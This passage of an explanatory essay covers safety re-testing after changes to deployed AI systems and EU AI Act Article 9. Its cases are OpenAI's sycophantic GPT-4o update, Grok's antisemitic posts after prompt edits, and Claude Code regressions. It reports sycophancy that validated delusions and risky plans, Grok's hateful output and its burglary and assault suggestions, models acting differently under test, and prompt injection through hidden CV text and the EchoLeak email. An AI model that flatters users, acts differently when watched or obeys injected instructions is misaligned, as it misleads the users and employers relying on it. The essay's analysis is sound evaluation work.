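# Re-testing AI systems for safety after every change, and the continuous risk-management duty in Article 9 of the EU AI Act

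## What a safety test before launch covers, and how its result goes out of date

A safety evaluation of an AI system is a repeatable test of whether the system behaves harmfully or breaks a stated rule. Companies usually run these tests before they release a product, then keep changing it. They move to a newer model, reword its instructions, adjust its settings or connect it to new data, and any of these changes can alter behaviour that the original test found acceptable. Testing again after a change is ordinary practice in software engineering, and for some AI systems it is also becoming a legal matter. Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires risk management for "high-risk" systems to be a "continuous iterative process" (European Commission, *Article 9*). How much re-testing that phrase requires is a legal question, but the answer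 depends on the technical question of what a test result covers and when it stops holding.

### The parts of a deployed system

One example is a CV-screening assistant that a software company (the vendor) sells to employers. An employer uploads a job advertisement and a batch of applications. The assistant scores each CV from 0 to 100, writes a few lines of reasons, and sorts the applicant into "invite", "refer to a recruiter" or "decline". The vendor did not train the language model that reads the CVs. Its software sends each CV to a hosted model, which another company (the model supplier) runs on its own servers and rents out.

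The score that a recruiter sees depends on a good deal besides that model:

- the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed and that determine how it responds to text;
- the system prompt, standing instructions that the vendor places before every CV ("score only against the listed criteria");
- settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the output;
- tools, here a function that writes the decision into the employer's applicant database;
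- retrieved data, here the job advertisement and the employer's hiring guidelines, which the software looks up and adds to the prompt;
- filters, for instance one that removes photographs and dates of birth before the model receives the CV;
- serving software, the programs that run the model on the supplier's machines.

Together these make up the configuration. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, uses the similar term "configured system" and counts the operating context as part of it. Keeping the context separate distinguishes a change in the system from a change in the world around it, and the two call for different remedies. The vendor controls most of the parts on the list, but the supplier controls the weights and the serving software.

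### Evaluations, baselines and gates

Suppose the vendor wants to know whether the assistant treats men and women alike. The vendor makes two versions of each of 500 CVs, identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's. The assistant scores both versions, and the pair fails if the scores differ by more than five points. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends such paired prompts for finding bias in products that contain language models. A few lines of code can score this test, but a person or a second language model has to grade tests that need judgement, such as checking that the written reasons never hint at an applicant's health.

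Suppose 6 of the 500 pairs fail, or 1.2%, and the vendor had decided beforehand to accept at most 2%. (All figures for the assistant are hypothetical.) The vendor releases the product and keeps the result as its safety baseline, the record against which it will compare later versions. The 1.2% figure alone would make a poor baseline. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to keep the full logs of inputs and outputs together with the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates and the settings for generation and scoring. Without those details, nobody may be able to interpret or reproduce the logs later. The guidance covers capability tests, not adversarial safety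 testing, but the same reasoning applies to both.

A regression is a behaviour that was acceptable before a change and is worse after it. To find regressions, the vendor runs a fixed set of test cases, called a regression suite, on every new configuration. Zhou proposes filling the suite with the product's core tasks and with failures the developer has already seen. The vendor compares the new version's results with the old one's and checks for broken constraints, such as a new factual error, a weaker refusal or a larger gap between groups. The wording of the outputs may differ. The vendor then applies a release gate, a set of rules written in advance for deciding from the comparison whether to release the change, hold it for review or reject it. If a bad change still gets through, the vendor can return users to the earlier configuration, which is called a rollback.

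### What one result establishes

The vendor found that this configuration failed the test on 1.2% of the 500 pairs, against a limit of 2%. That result applies only to this configuration, this test and these pairs.

According to Srivastava, evidence supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period that produced it. Even with a frozen configuration, the same CV can score 71 on one run and 68 on the next. Setting the temperature to zero does not entirely prevent this, because the supplier's servers process requests in batches, and the batching can affect the output. A careful tester therefore runs each case several times.

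A test also depends on the inputs used. If the 500 CVs came from applicants for office jobs, the result gives little information about nurses or lorry drivers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls evaluations before release valuable but notes that most take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use.

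The test covers only some of the ways the assistant could discriminate. Swapping first names will not reveal whether it marks down career breaks, which may disadvantage women whatever name is on the application. Language models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this can happen without any remark in the model's output that would reveal it.

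Somebody chose the threshold. If real applications behaved like the test pairs, changing the first name would move the scores of about 600 out of 50,000 applicants by more than five points. Whether that is tolerable is a judgement about harm, and people can revise that judgement even if no scores change.

The result of a pre-launch safety test remains true of the day the vendor obtained it, but it may not hold later, for any of four reasons.

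### Four ways in which a result expires

A test result most obviously goes out of date when someone changes the system. Zhou names three events that should trigger a new run of the regression suite: a new model or model supplier, a revision of the prompt templates or of the method for ranking retrieved documents, and a major update to the documents themselves. The vendor of the CV assistant would do well to add changes to settings, tools and filters. Some changes happen without the vendor's knowledge. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for businesses, describes a travel assistant instructed to list non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update to the hosted model, it occasionally ignores the instruction. No error message appears, and weeks pass before anyone recognises the pattern. The guide describes the danger as "slight wrongness, consistently, across a large volume of interactions".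 Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed system behaves, whether or not anyone intended or announced it.

A result can also go out of date while the configuration stays the same, because the users or their circumstances change. Applicants learn to write their CVs with chatbots, so the applications all sound alike and the scores depend on trivial differences. Recruiters who used to read every file start to trust the ranking and open only the top ten. An employer that bought the assistant for hiring begins to use it for promotions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the same kinds of change: shifting data, users who adapt to the system's outputs, and unplanned uses. Its example of an unplanned use is Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, which users steered into abusive posts. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes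 the evidence behind a decision as decaying at a different rate for each system, until it falls below the minimum that the decision needs. This description fits slow changes among users better than a replacement of the model, which can make a result irrelevant overnight.

In other cases the system and its users stay the same, but people learn more about the system because someone finds a new attack or designs a better test. In 2025 researchers disclosed "EchoLeak", a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a specially written email could trigger unintended behaviour and expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft patched the flaw, but an earlier test that contained no such email could not have found it. Similarly, an applicant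 could attack the CV assistant by hiding a line of white text on a white background that instructs the model to award full marks. Fixed collections of attack prompts go out of date as new attacks appear, so Zhou suggests sorting through those that succeed and turning a selection of them into regression tests. Once the test changes, the old 1.2% is no longer comparable with new figures, and the vendor also has to run the revised test on the old configuration to get a baseline.

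Changes that are harmless on their own can interact. Suppose an employer adds a sentence favouring "continuous employment" to its hiring guidelines. This doesn't affect scores, because the system prompt tells the model to use the guidelines only for wording its reasons. In the same month, the vendor rewrites the prompt so that the guidelines also count towards the score. That edit would be harmless with the old guidelines, but together the two changes make the assistant mark down parents who took leave. If the failure rate on a test of career breaks is 1% with neither change, 1% with either one alone and 6% with both, the whole five-point increase comes from the interaction, and testing each change only on its own would have missed it. *AI Assurance* rates a simultaneous change of model and prompt as the riskiest kind of update, and recommends that developers isolate each variable before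 they validate the combination. This is practical for two changes, which give four configurations to test, but five changes give 32. A vendor with limited time should at least test the exact combination it is about to release, and test the changes separately only if that test fails.

Small losses can also add up. If each of ten updates raises the failure rate by half a percentage point, and the release gate allows a rise of one point over the previous version, all ten pass and the failure rate ends up five points higher. A gate that compared every version with the original baseline would stop the third update. Srivastava acknowledges that the method leaves out this build-up and advises organisations to set their own cumulative limit.

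### What re-running the tests can catch

Running the regression suite at each change addresses both altered systems and interacting changes, because it tests the new configuration before users encounter it. This works only if the vendor knows that something has changed. A vendor can't safely assume it will know when a hosted model changes, so *AI Assurance* recommends running the tests continuously, not just at release.

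Shifting users and new attacks are another matter. If the vendor runs the same 500 pairs on the same configuration a year later, it will get roughly the same 1.2%, whatever has happened to the applicants in the meantime. It needs monitoring, which shows what real applications and real decisions now look like, and it needs to revise the tests in the light of what it finds. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for the design of safer language-model systems, accordingly asks developers to try each update on two sets of cases, a persistent regression set and a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. It also offers a simple measure of drift. Let g_t(x) be the kind of outcome that version t gives for request x. For the CV assistant that is invite, refer or decline. The drift between two successive versions is then the probability that the outcomes differ:

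D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_(t+1)(x)]

If 30 of 1,000 stored CVs move from one category to another after an update, the drift, D, is about 3%. Some of the 30 may be corrections, so the vendor can't judge from D alone whether the update did harm, but it can read those 30 files to check. D also excludes changes within a category, so it is zero for an assistant that declines the same people as before but now gives insulting reasons.

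Proposals for re-testing match the work to the change, rather than repeating every test after every edit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI systems with bodies, warns that "a deployment claim can lapse without an obvious failure". It recommends targeted regression tests after minor changes, and a new evaluation of the whole system after changes to matters such as core behaviour or physical authority. Srivastava turns the same idea into a lookup table. For each piece of evidence, the developer declares which parts of the configuration it depends on, and how strongly. When a critical part changes, a patch calls for a person to review the evidence, a minor change calls for a new test, and a major change makes the evidence invalid. When a peripheral part changes, even a major change calls for no more than a review. The scheme reduces re-testing,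 but Srivastava has not tested it in practice, and it relies on the declarations being accurate. A vendor that wrongly lists the hiring guidelines as peripheral to its bias results would skip the test that catches the penalty for parental leave.

The audit before launch is still useful. It can find whole classes of failure before they reach anyone, as Vadlamani and colleagues grant, and at that stage the vendor can still retrain, redesign or abandon the product, whereas corrections to a live system have to be quick and partial. It also supplies the baseline for later tests. The failures it finds stay informative for longer than the passes, because one hidden instruction that raises a score proves that the attack is possible, while a hundred failed attempts are much weaker evidence that the next one will fail. The vendor should presume that a successful attack is still possible until a new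 test shows otherwise.

### Who is who under the AI Act

According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Parts of the Act already apply, and it takes full effect in 2028.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for money or free. The vendor is the provider of the CV assistant. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, so each employer that screens applicants with the assistant is a deployer. According to the Commission's *Article 25* page, an employer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the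 provider's obligations.

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the list includes systems for analysing and filtering job applications, such as CV screening tools. Angene (2026) reports in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that materially influences an employment decision may still be high-risk even when a human makes the final decision.

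A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own systems. The hosted model behind the assistant is an example, and the model supplier is its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, offering the model to customers over the internet counts as placing it on the market. The supplier's duties come from a separate chapter of the Act. Article 9 binds the vendor, as provider of the high-risk system, even though the supplier can change the weights on which the vendor's test results depend. Article 9 also does not cover an ordinary chat assistant that its provider does not intend for any high-risk use. The public record of updates gone wrong begins with chat assistants of this kind.

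## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: a sycophantic model that passed its checks

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind its assistant ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault usually called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example through flattery, instead of improving its answers. The new version had passed OpenAI's review, but the company withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

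### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback for the next two days. By Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without changing the model. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

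Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post in which ChatGPT called a user's plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

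### How the training came to favour flattery

By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, developers test many small training adjustments separately, then combine them and evaluate the resulting model for launch. The model first learns from examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weights on these signals shape how the trained model behaves.

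The April update combined changes in how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI suspects that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

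An example with invented figures shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the primary signal carries 80% of the weight and user feedback 20%, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.58. If the split is 60 to 40, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.60. So if the primary signal started with all the weight, two changes that each moved 20 percentage points to user feedback would look harmless when tested separately but would together reverse the ranking.

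OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither of its two accounts describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. In the shorter account, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer one, it added that ChatGPT's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

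### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI did test the combined version, in a review with four parts.

Offline evaluations test a model on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI's tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.

Experts also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but according to OpenAI nobody explicitly flagged it in this testing, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style.

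The safety evaluations, which could stop a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do harm, and partly with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Tests for malicious use would not detect a model flattering an ordinary user about a foolish business plan. OpenAI does not report this model's safety scores, but the update presumably passed, because OpenAI normally runs these checks before it tests a model with the public.

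The last part was a small A/B test, in which OpenAI gave some users the new model and compared their reactions with everyone else's, using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new model.

A blocking evaluation can stop a release, whereas a tracking evaluation only records whether a behaviour is getting better or worse. OpenAI had tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used them more for tracking than for blocking. Its release process had neither kind of test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

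### User ratings against expert doubts

OpenAI's only warning was its testers' subjective unease, and all of its measurements favored releasing the update. It chose to release the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The decision was easier to defend at the time, because "slightly off" is a vague complaint and people who work on a model's style every day may dislike changes that users would welcome. But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because its measures included thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained partly to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, even if its answers haven't improved.

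According to a New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a candidate labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway to favour engagement. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. On OpenAI's account, testers noticed that something was wrong but did not identify the fault. On either account, OpenAI gave favourable user metrics more weight than expert judgement, which Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered the biggest mistake of the episode.

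OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a few days to test whether the testers' doubts were justified. For example, staff could have written 50 prompts in which users describe bad plans, collected answers from the old and new models, and compared them without knowing which model wrote which. That would have given the decision-makers a number to compare with the A/B results.

### Would running the same tests again have helped?

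Repeating the same tests would almost certainly not have exposed the model's sycophancy. Repetition helps when a fault appears only some of the time. If each run has an independent 10% chance of exposing the fault, 20 runs will expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if none of the questions invites flattery, or the graders don't mark it down, every run has zero chance of exposing the fault.

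A larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the model. A longer one might have helped, because people who enjoy flattery at first may find it annoying after a fortnight. This fits OpenAI's admission, in its shorter account, that it did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. But if users were already returning more often, as the Times reported, a longer test that counted return visits might have favoured the sycophantic model even more.

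Re-running the test suite becomes useful once it includes a test for sycophancy. Even then, OpenAI would need an absolute limit as well as a comparison with the last accepted version, because that version may itself be too sycophantic. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems.

### What OpenAI promised

The longer account contains these commitments:

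- OpenAI will formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.
- It will add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- It will give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing.
- It will improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
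- In some cases it will let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- It will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### Sycophancy scores in later system cards

About three months later, OpenAI published sycophancy scores in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, its successor gpt-5-main scored 0.052, and the slower gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of gpt-5-main's answers was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

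OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to satisfy the scoring method in particular. The results from live traffic are somewhat reassuring because those conversations were new. However, OpenAI compared the model with the latest GPT-4o, not the version withdrawn in April, so the scores do not show whether the new test would have caught that version.

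OpenAI next changed its chatbot's tone a week after launching GPT-5, which users had found cold. It had already restored GPT-4o just over 24 hours after announcing its retirement, as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. The update made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with touches such as "Good question". Dataconomy's *GPT-5 is now friendlier than before* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy over the previous GPT-5 personality, but the announcement gave no scores. The April release had lacked this check, a comparison with the previous version on the behaviour the change was most likely to damage.

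OpenAI gives no sycophancy score in its later *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), in the safety sections of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), or in the sections on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI may still run the test internally, but readers of these sections cannot tell.

They do report on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* of October 2025 included a new test for it and compared the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model. By November OpenAI had added tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania to its standard checks before release. These tests cover some of the most serious harm that a sycophantic model can do. They can't replace a sycophancy test, because a model can praise a terrible business plan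 without encouraging anyone to depend on the model. Willison also complained in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum* that OpenAI gives hardly any detail about what its benchmarks test.

### Whether bad results now block a release

OpenAI has released models that scored worse than their predecessors. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features* reports emotional reliance scores, where higher is better, of 0.688 for the default model in August 2025, 0.986 for the default model in October, and 0.945 for its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, in November. If the score is the share of acceptable answers, failures rose nearly fourfold between October and November, from 1.4% to 5.5%, but stayed far below August's 31.2%. Whether GPT-5.1 counts as a regression therefore depends on which version it is compared with.

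GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, scored 0.884 on self-harm, worse than GPT-5.2 Instant's 0.936. OpenAI launched it after online experiments showed no increase in undesirable self-harm responses, and said it would investigate why the offline and online results differed. As in April 2025, the company gave evidence from live use more weight than a warning sign. The evidence was better this time because reviewers had looked for harmful answers instead of counting satisfied users.

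Two months later GPT-5.5 Instant scored significantly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore (0.703 against 0.867) and on sexual content (0.806 against 0.857). OpenAI released it with an additional safeguard against graphic erotic content, and with tighter limits on both categories for users it believes may be under 18. In these cases OpenAI explained the worse score or added a safeguard, and the score did not automatically stop the launch. These cases don't prove that OpenAI never blocks a model for its behaviour, because system cards describe only the models it released.

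Before OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra widely available inside the company, the model had to pass new alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. The alignment tests that OpenAI describes in the card mostly check whether a model ignores restrictions or deceives users while carrying out tasks, and none of them measures flattery.

OpenAI also has a way to keep its test inputs current. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it took recent conversations between users and the previous model, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. Software then labelled the new answers so that the company could estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. OpenAI predicted, for example, that about 0.056% of the model's turns might break the harassment policy before other safeguards acted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026)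 calls the method experimental and warns that it is sometimes significantly biased. Recent conversations would include many about bad business plans, but the software would miss flattering answers unless it had been set up to detect them.

The evidence on the remaining promises is thinner. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5 before its release, which resembles the promised alpha phase, although selected partners differ from ordinary users who volunteer. OpenAI now publishes safety reports for some smaller updates, and its *Deployment safety* page lists one for a change to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026. OpenAI also announces changes of style. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes release notes that describe the new answers as easier to read and "more natural in everyday conversations". The quoted passage mentions the loss of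 one feature, but none of the known limitations in the model's behaviour that OpenAI had promised to explain.

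## Prompt and settings changes at xAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model's weights, but a deployed system can also get worse while its weights stay the same. In May and July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted inflammatory political material after changes to its instructions. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that each worsened the performance of Claude Code, its assistant for programmers. Both companies traced these problems to the instructions and software around the model.

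### Grok in May 2025: an edit that bypassed review

Users of the social network X ask Grok questions by tagging "@grok" in a post, and the bot answers in public. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the bot's system prompt to make it give "a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement that VentureBeat reproduced. xAI did not name the person or disclose the wording of the edit.

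*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. When a user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate, the bot wrote about attacks on white farmers and never mentioned baseball. The same reply called the genocide claim "highly debated" and noted that South African courts had rejected it. A test that looked only for hateful statements might have passed this reply, but a test of whether the bot answers the question would have failed it. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* reports the same kind of reply from several accounts, so one user's history was not the cause.

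xAI gave a starting time for the change but no end. The replies stopped "within a few hours", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and Fortune (2025) reported late on Thursday morning, New York time, that the issue appeared resolved. The behaviour therefore lasted at most about 29 hours.

In the same week, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. A group of US lawmakers later noted that xAI had also linked this comment to the unauthorised modification (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). It is hard to see how an instruction on one political topic would produce doubts about another, and nobody outside xAI can check without the text of the instruction.

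xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, but said that someone had "circumvented" it. Something similar had happened in February. Users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, replied that an employee "pushed the change because they thought it would help", and that xAI reverted it once users pointed it out. In a post that Willison preserved, Babuschkin added that the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. So xAI knew three months before the May incident that one person could change the instructions of a public chatbot alone.

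After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock to catch what automated systems missed.

### Grok in July 2025: old instructions return

Less than eight weeks later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated code that prepares X posts for the bot. As a side effect, the update appended eleven retired instructions to the model's input. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third was to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

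By Tuesday Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". It repeated an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames in a reply about an account with the name Steinberg. Jewish Insider reported that it also offered detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him. xAI said that staff noticed undesired replies that morning and disabled the bot on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. The bot therefore kept posting for more than three hours after staff noticed the problem, despite the monitoring team promised in May. xAI did not mention in its account any rollback to the previous evening's code.

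Another prompt change makes the cause harder to establish. According to JNS, xAI told Grok on 6 July not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The published prompt included this line, with the condition that such claims be well substantiated, and xAI removed it that Tuesday, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. Willison at first suspected this line and a neighbouring one about media bias. In a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) dates to late Friday, xAI instead blamed the retired instructions and did not mention the 6 July line. The retired instructions may have caused the behaviour alone or interacted with the newer line.

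The episode also showed that xAI's published prompts could be incomplete. Willison pointed out that the instructions xAI blamed had never been in its public collection. xAI copied prompts there by hand, so the public could review only what it had copied. Willison suggested updating the collection automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

It is unclear what xAI tested before the July update. The company said it usually evaluated a new model by itself, connected it to the bot, and then tested the whole system, including the bot's special prompt, against the range of personas found on X. It did not say whether it had done this for a change to the surrounding code. In August its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok and called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". xAI may have tested the updated system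 and missed a severe fault, or it may have tested the prompt that its engineers intended to use, a configuration that users never received.

Afterwards xAI deleted the instructions, rebuilt the system, and replayed the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. It also announced more monitoring and new pre-release processes, but gave few details. Within days it had to change the prompt again. Grok 4, which replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, had no surname. When users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme, which came from the previous version's failure. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity.

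### How ablation finds the responsible line

xAI identified the three lines quoted above through ablation, which means removing part of a system and measuring what changes. For a prompt, the tester first runs a set of test cases with the full text, then deletes one line, runs the same cases again, restores the line and moves on to the next. Let h(P) be the share of harmful replies under the full prompt P. The effect of line i is then

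d_i = h(P) − h(P without line i)

Suppose the tester replays 200 threads and 12% of the replies are harmful under the full prompt. (These figures are invented, since xAI published none.) If deleting the line about tone lowers the share to 3%, that line accounts for nine percentage points. If deleting the line that forbids links leaves the share at 12%, that line has no measurable effect. Testing eleven lines takes twelve runs, one with the full prompt and one for each deletion.

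The method can miss lines that duplicate each other's effect. Suppose the line about tone and the line about replying like a human are each enough to make Grok echo a hateful thread. Deleting either one leaves the other in place, so both appear harmless. The tester can catch such lines by also adding each line on its own to a clean prompt, but this second test misses lines that do harm only together. Doing both tests takes 24 runs, while testing every combination of the eleven lines would take 2,048.

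Test results depend on the cases used. xAI found that the retired prompt lines made Grok reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, so testing with polite questions about the news would have revealed little or no effect.

Ablation also leaves open whether the prompt was the whole cause. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small edit to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism, so the deeper fault lay in how xAI had trained Grok. Members of Congress made a similar argument about Grok's training data and weights. Lim answered that no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning was involved. These claims can all be true, since the prompt update can explain why Grok's behaviour changed overnight and weak safety training can explain why it became so extreme. Adding the same eleven lines to the prompts of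 several companies' models and replaying the same threads would show how much depended on Grok's weights.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code lets Anthropic's models read a programmer's files, edit them and run commands. In April 2026, after weeks of complaints that Claude Code had become less capable, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the product. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected.

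The first change was to Claude Code's "effort" level, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product, but users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default. On 7 April it reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

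The second was a bug in how Claude Code handled Claude's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can refer back to why it made earlier edits. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After a period of inactivity the cached text expires, and the whole conversation has to be processed again. On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce this reprocessing by clearing old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the code cleared it on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated clearing also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Anthropic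 fixed the bug on 10 April.

The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic called the conditions that triggered it a corner case, but they were less rare for some users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated spending more time in such "stale" sessions than in fresh ones, and had eleven open when writing. A test that simulated an hour's pause and then checked the reasoning over several more turns would have exposed the bug.

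The third change was an instruction in Claude Code's system prompt to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and the instruction went live with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

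This evidence is modest, because Anthropic does not say how large the evaluation was or how many others it ran, and a developer who runs many evaluations should expect some scores to drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the same drop appeared in two models. The decision to delete two sentences from the prompt did not need much proof anyway, since the change takes almost no effort.

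### Why the faults were hard to tell apart

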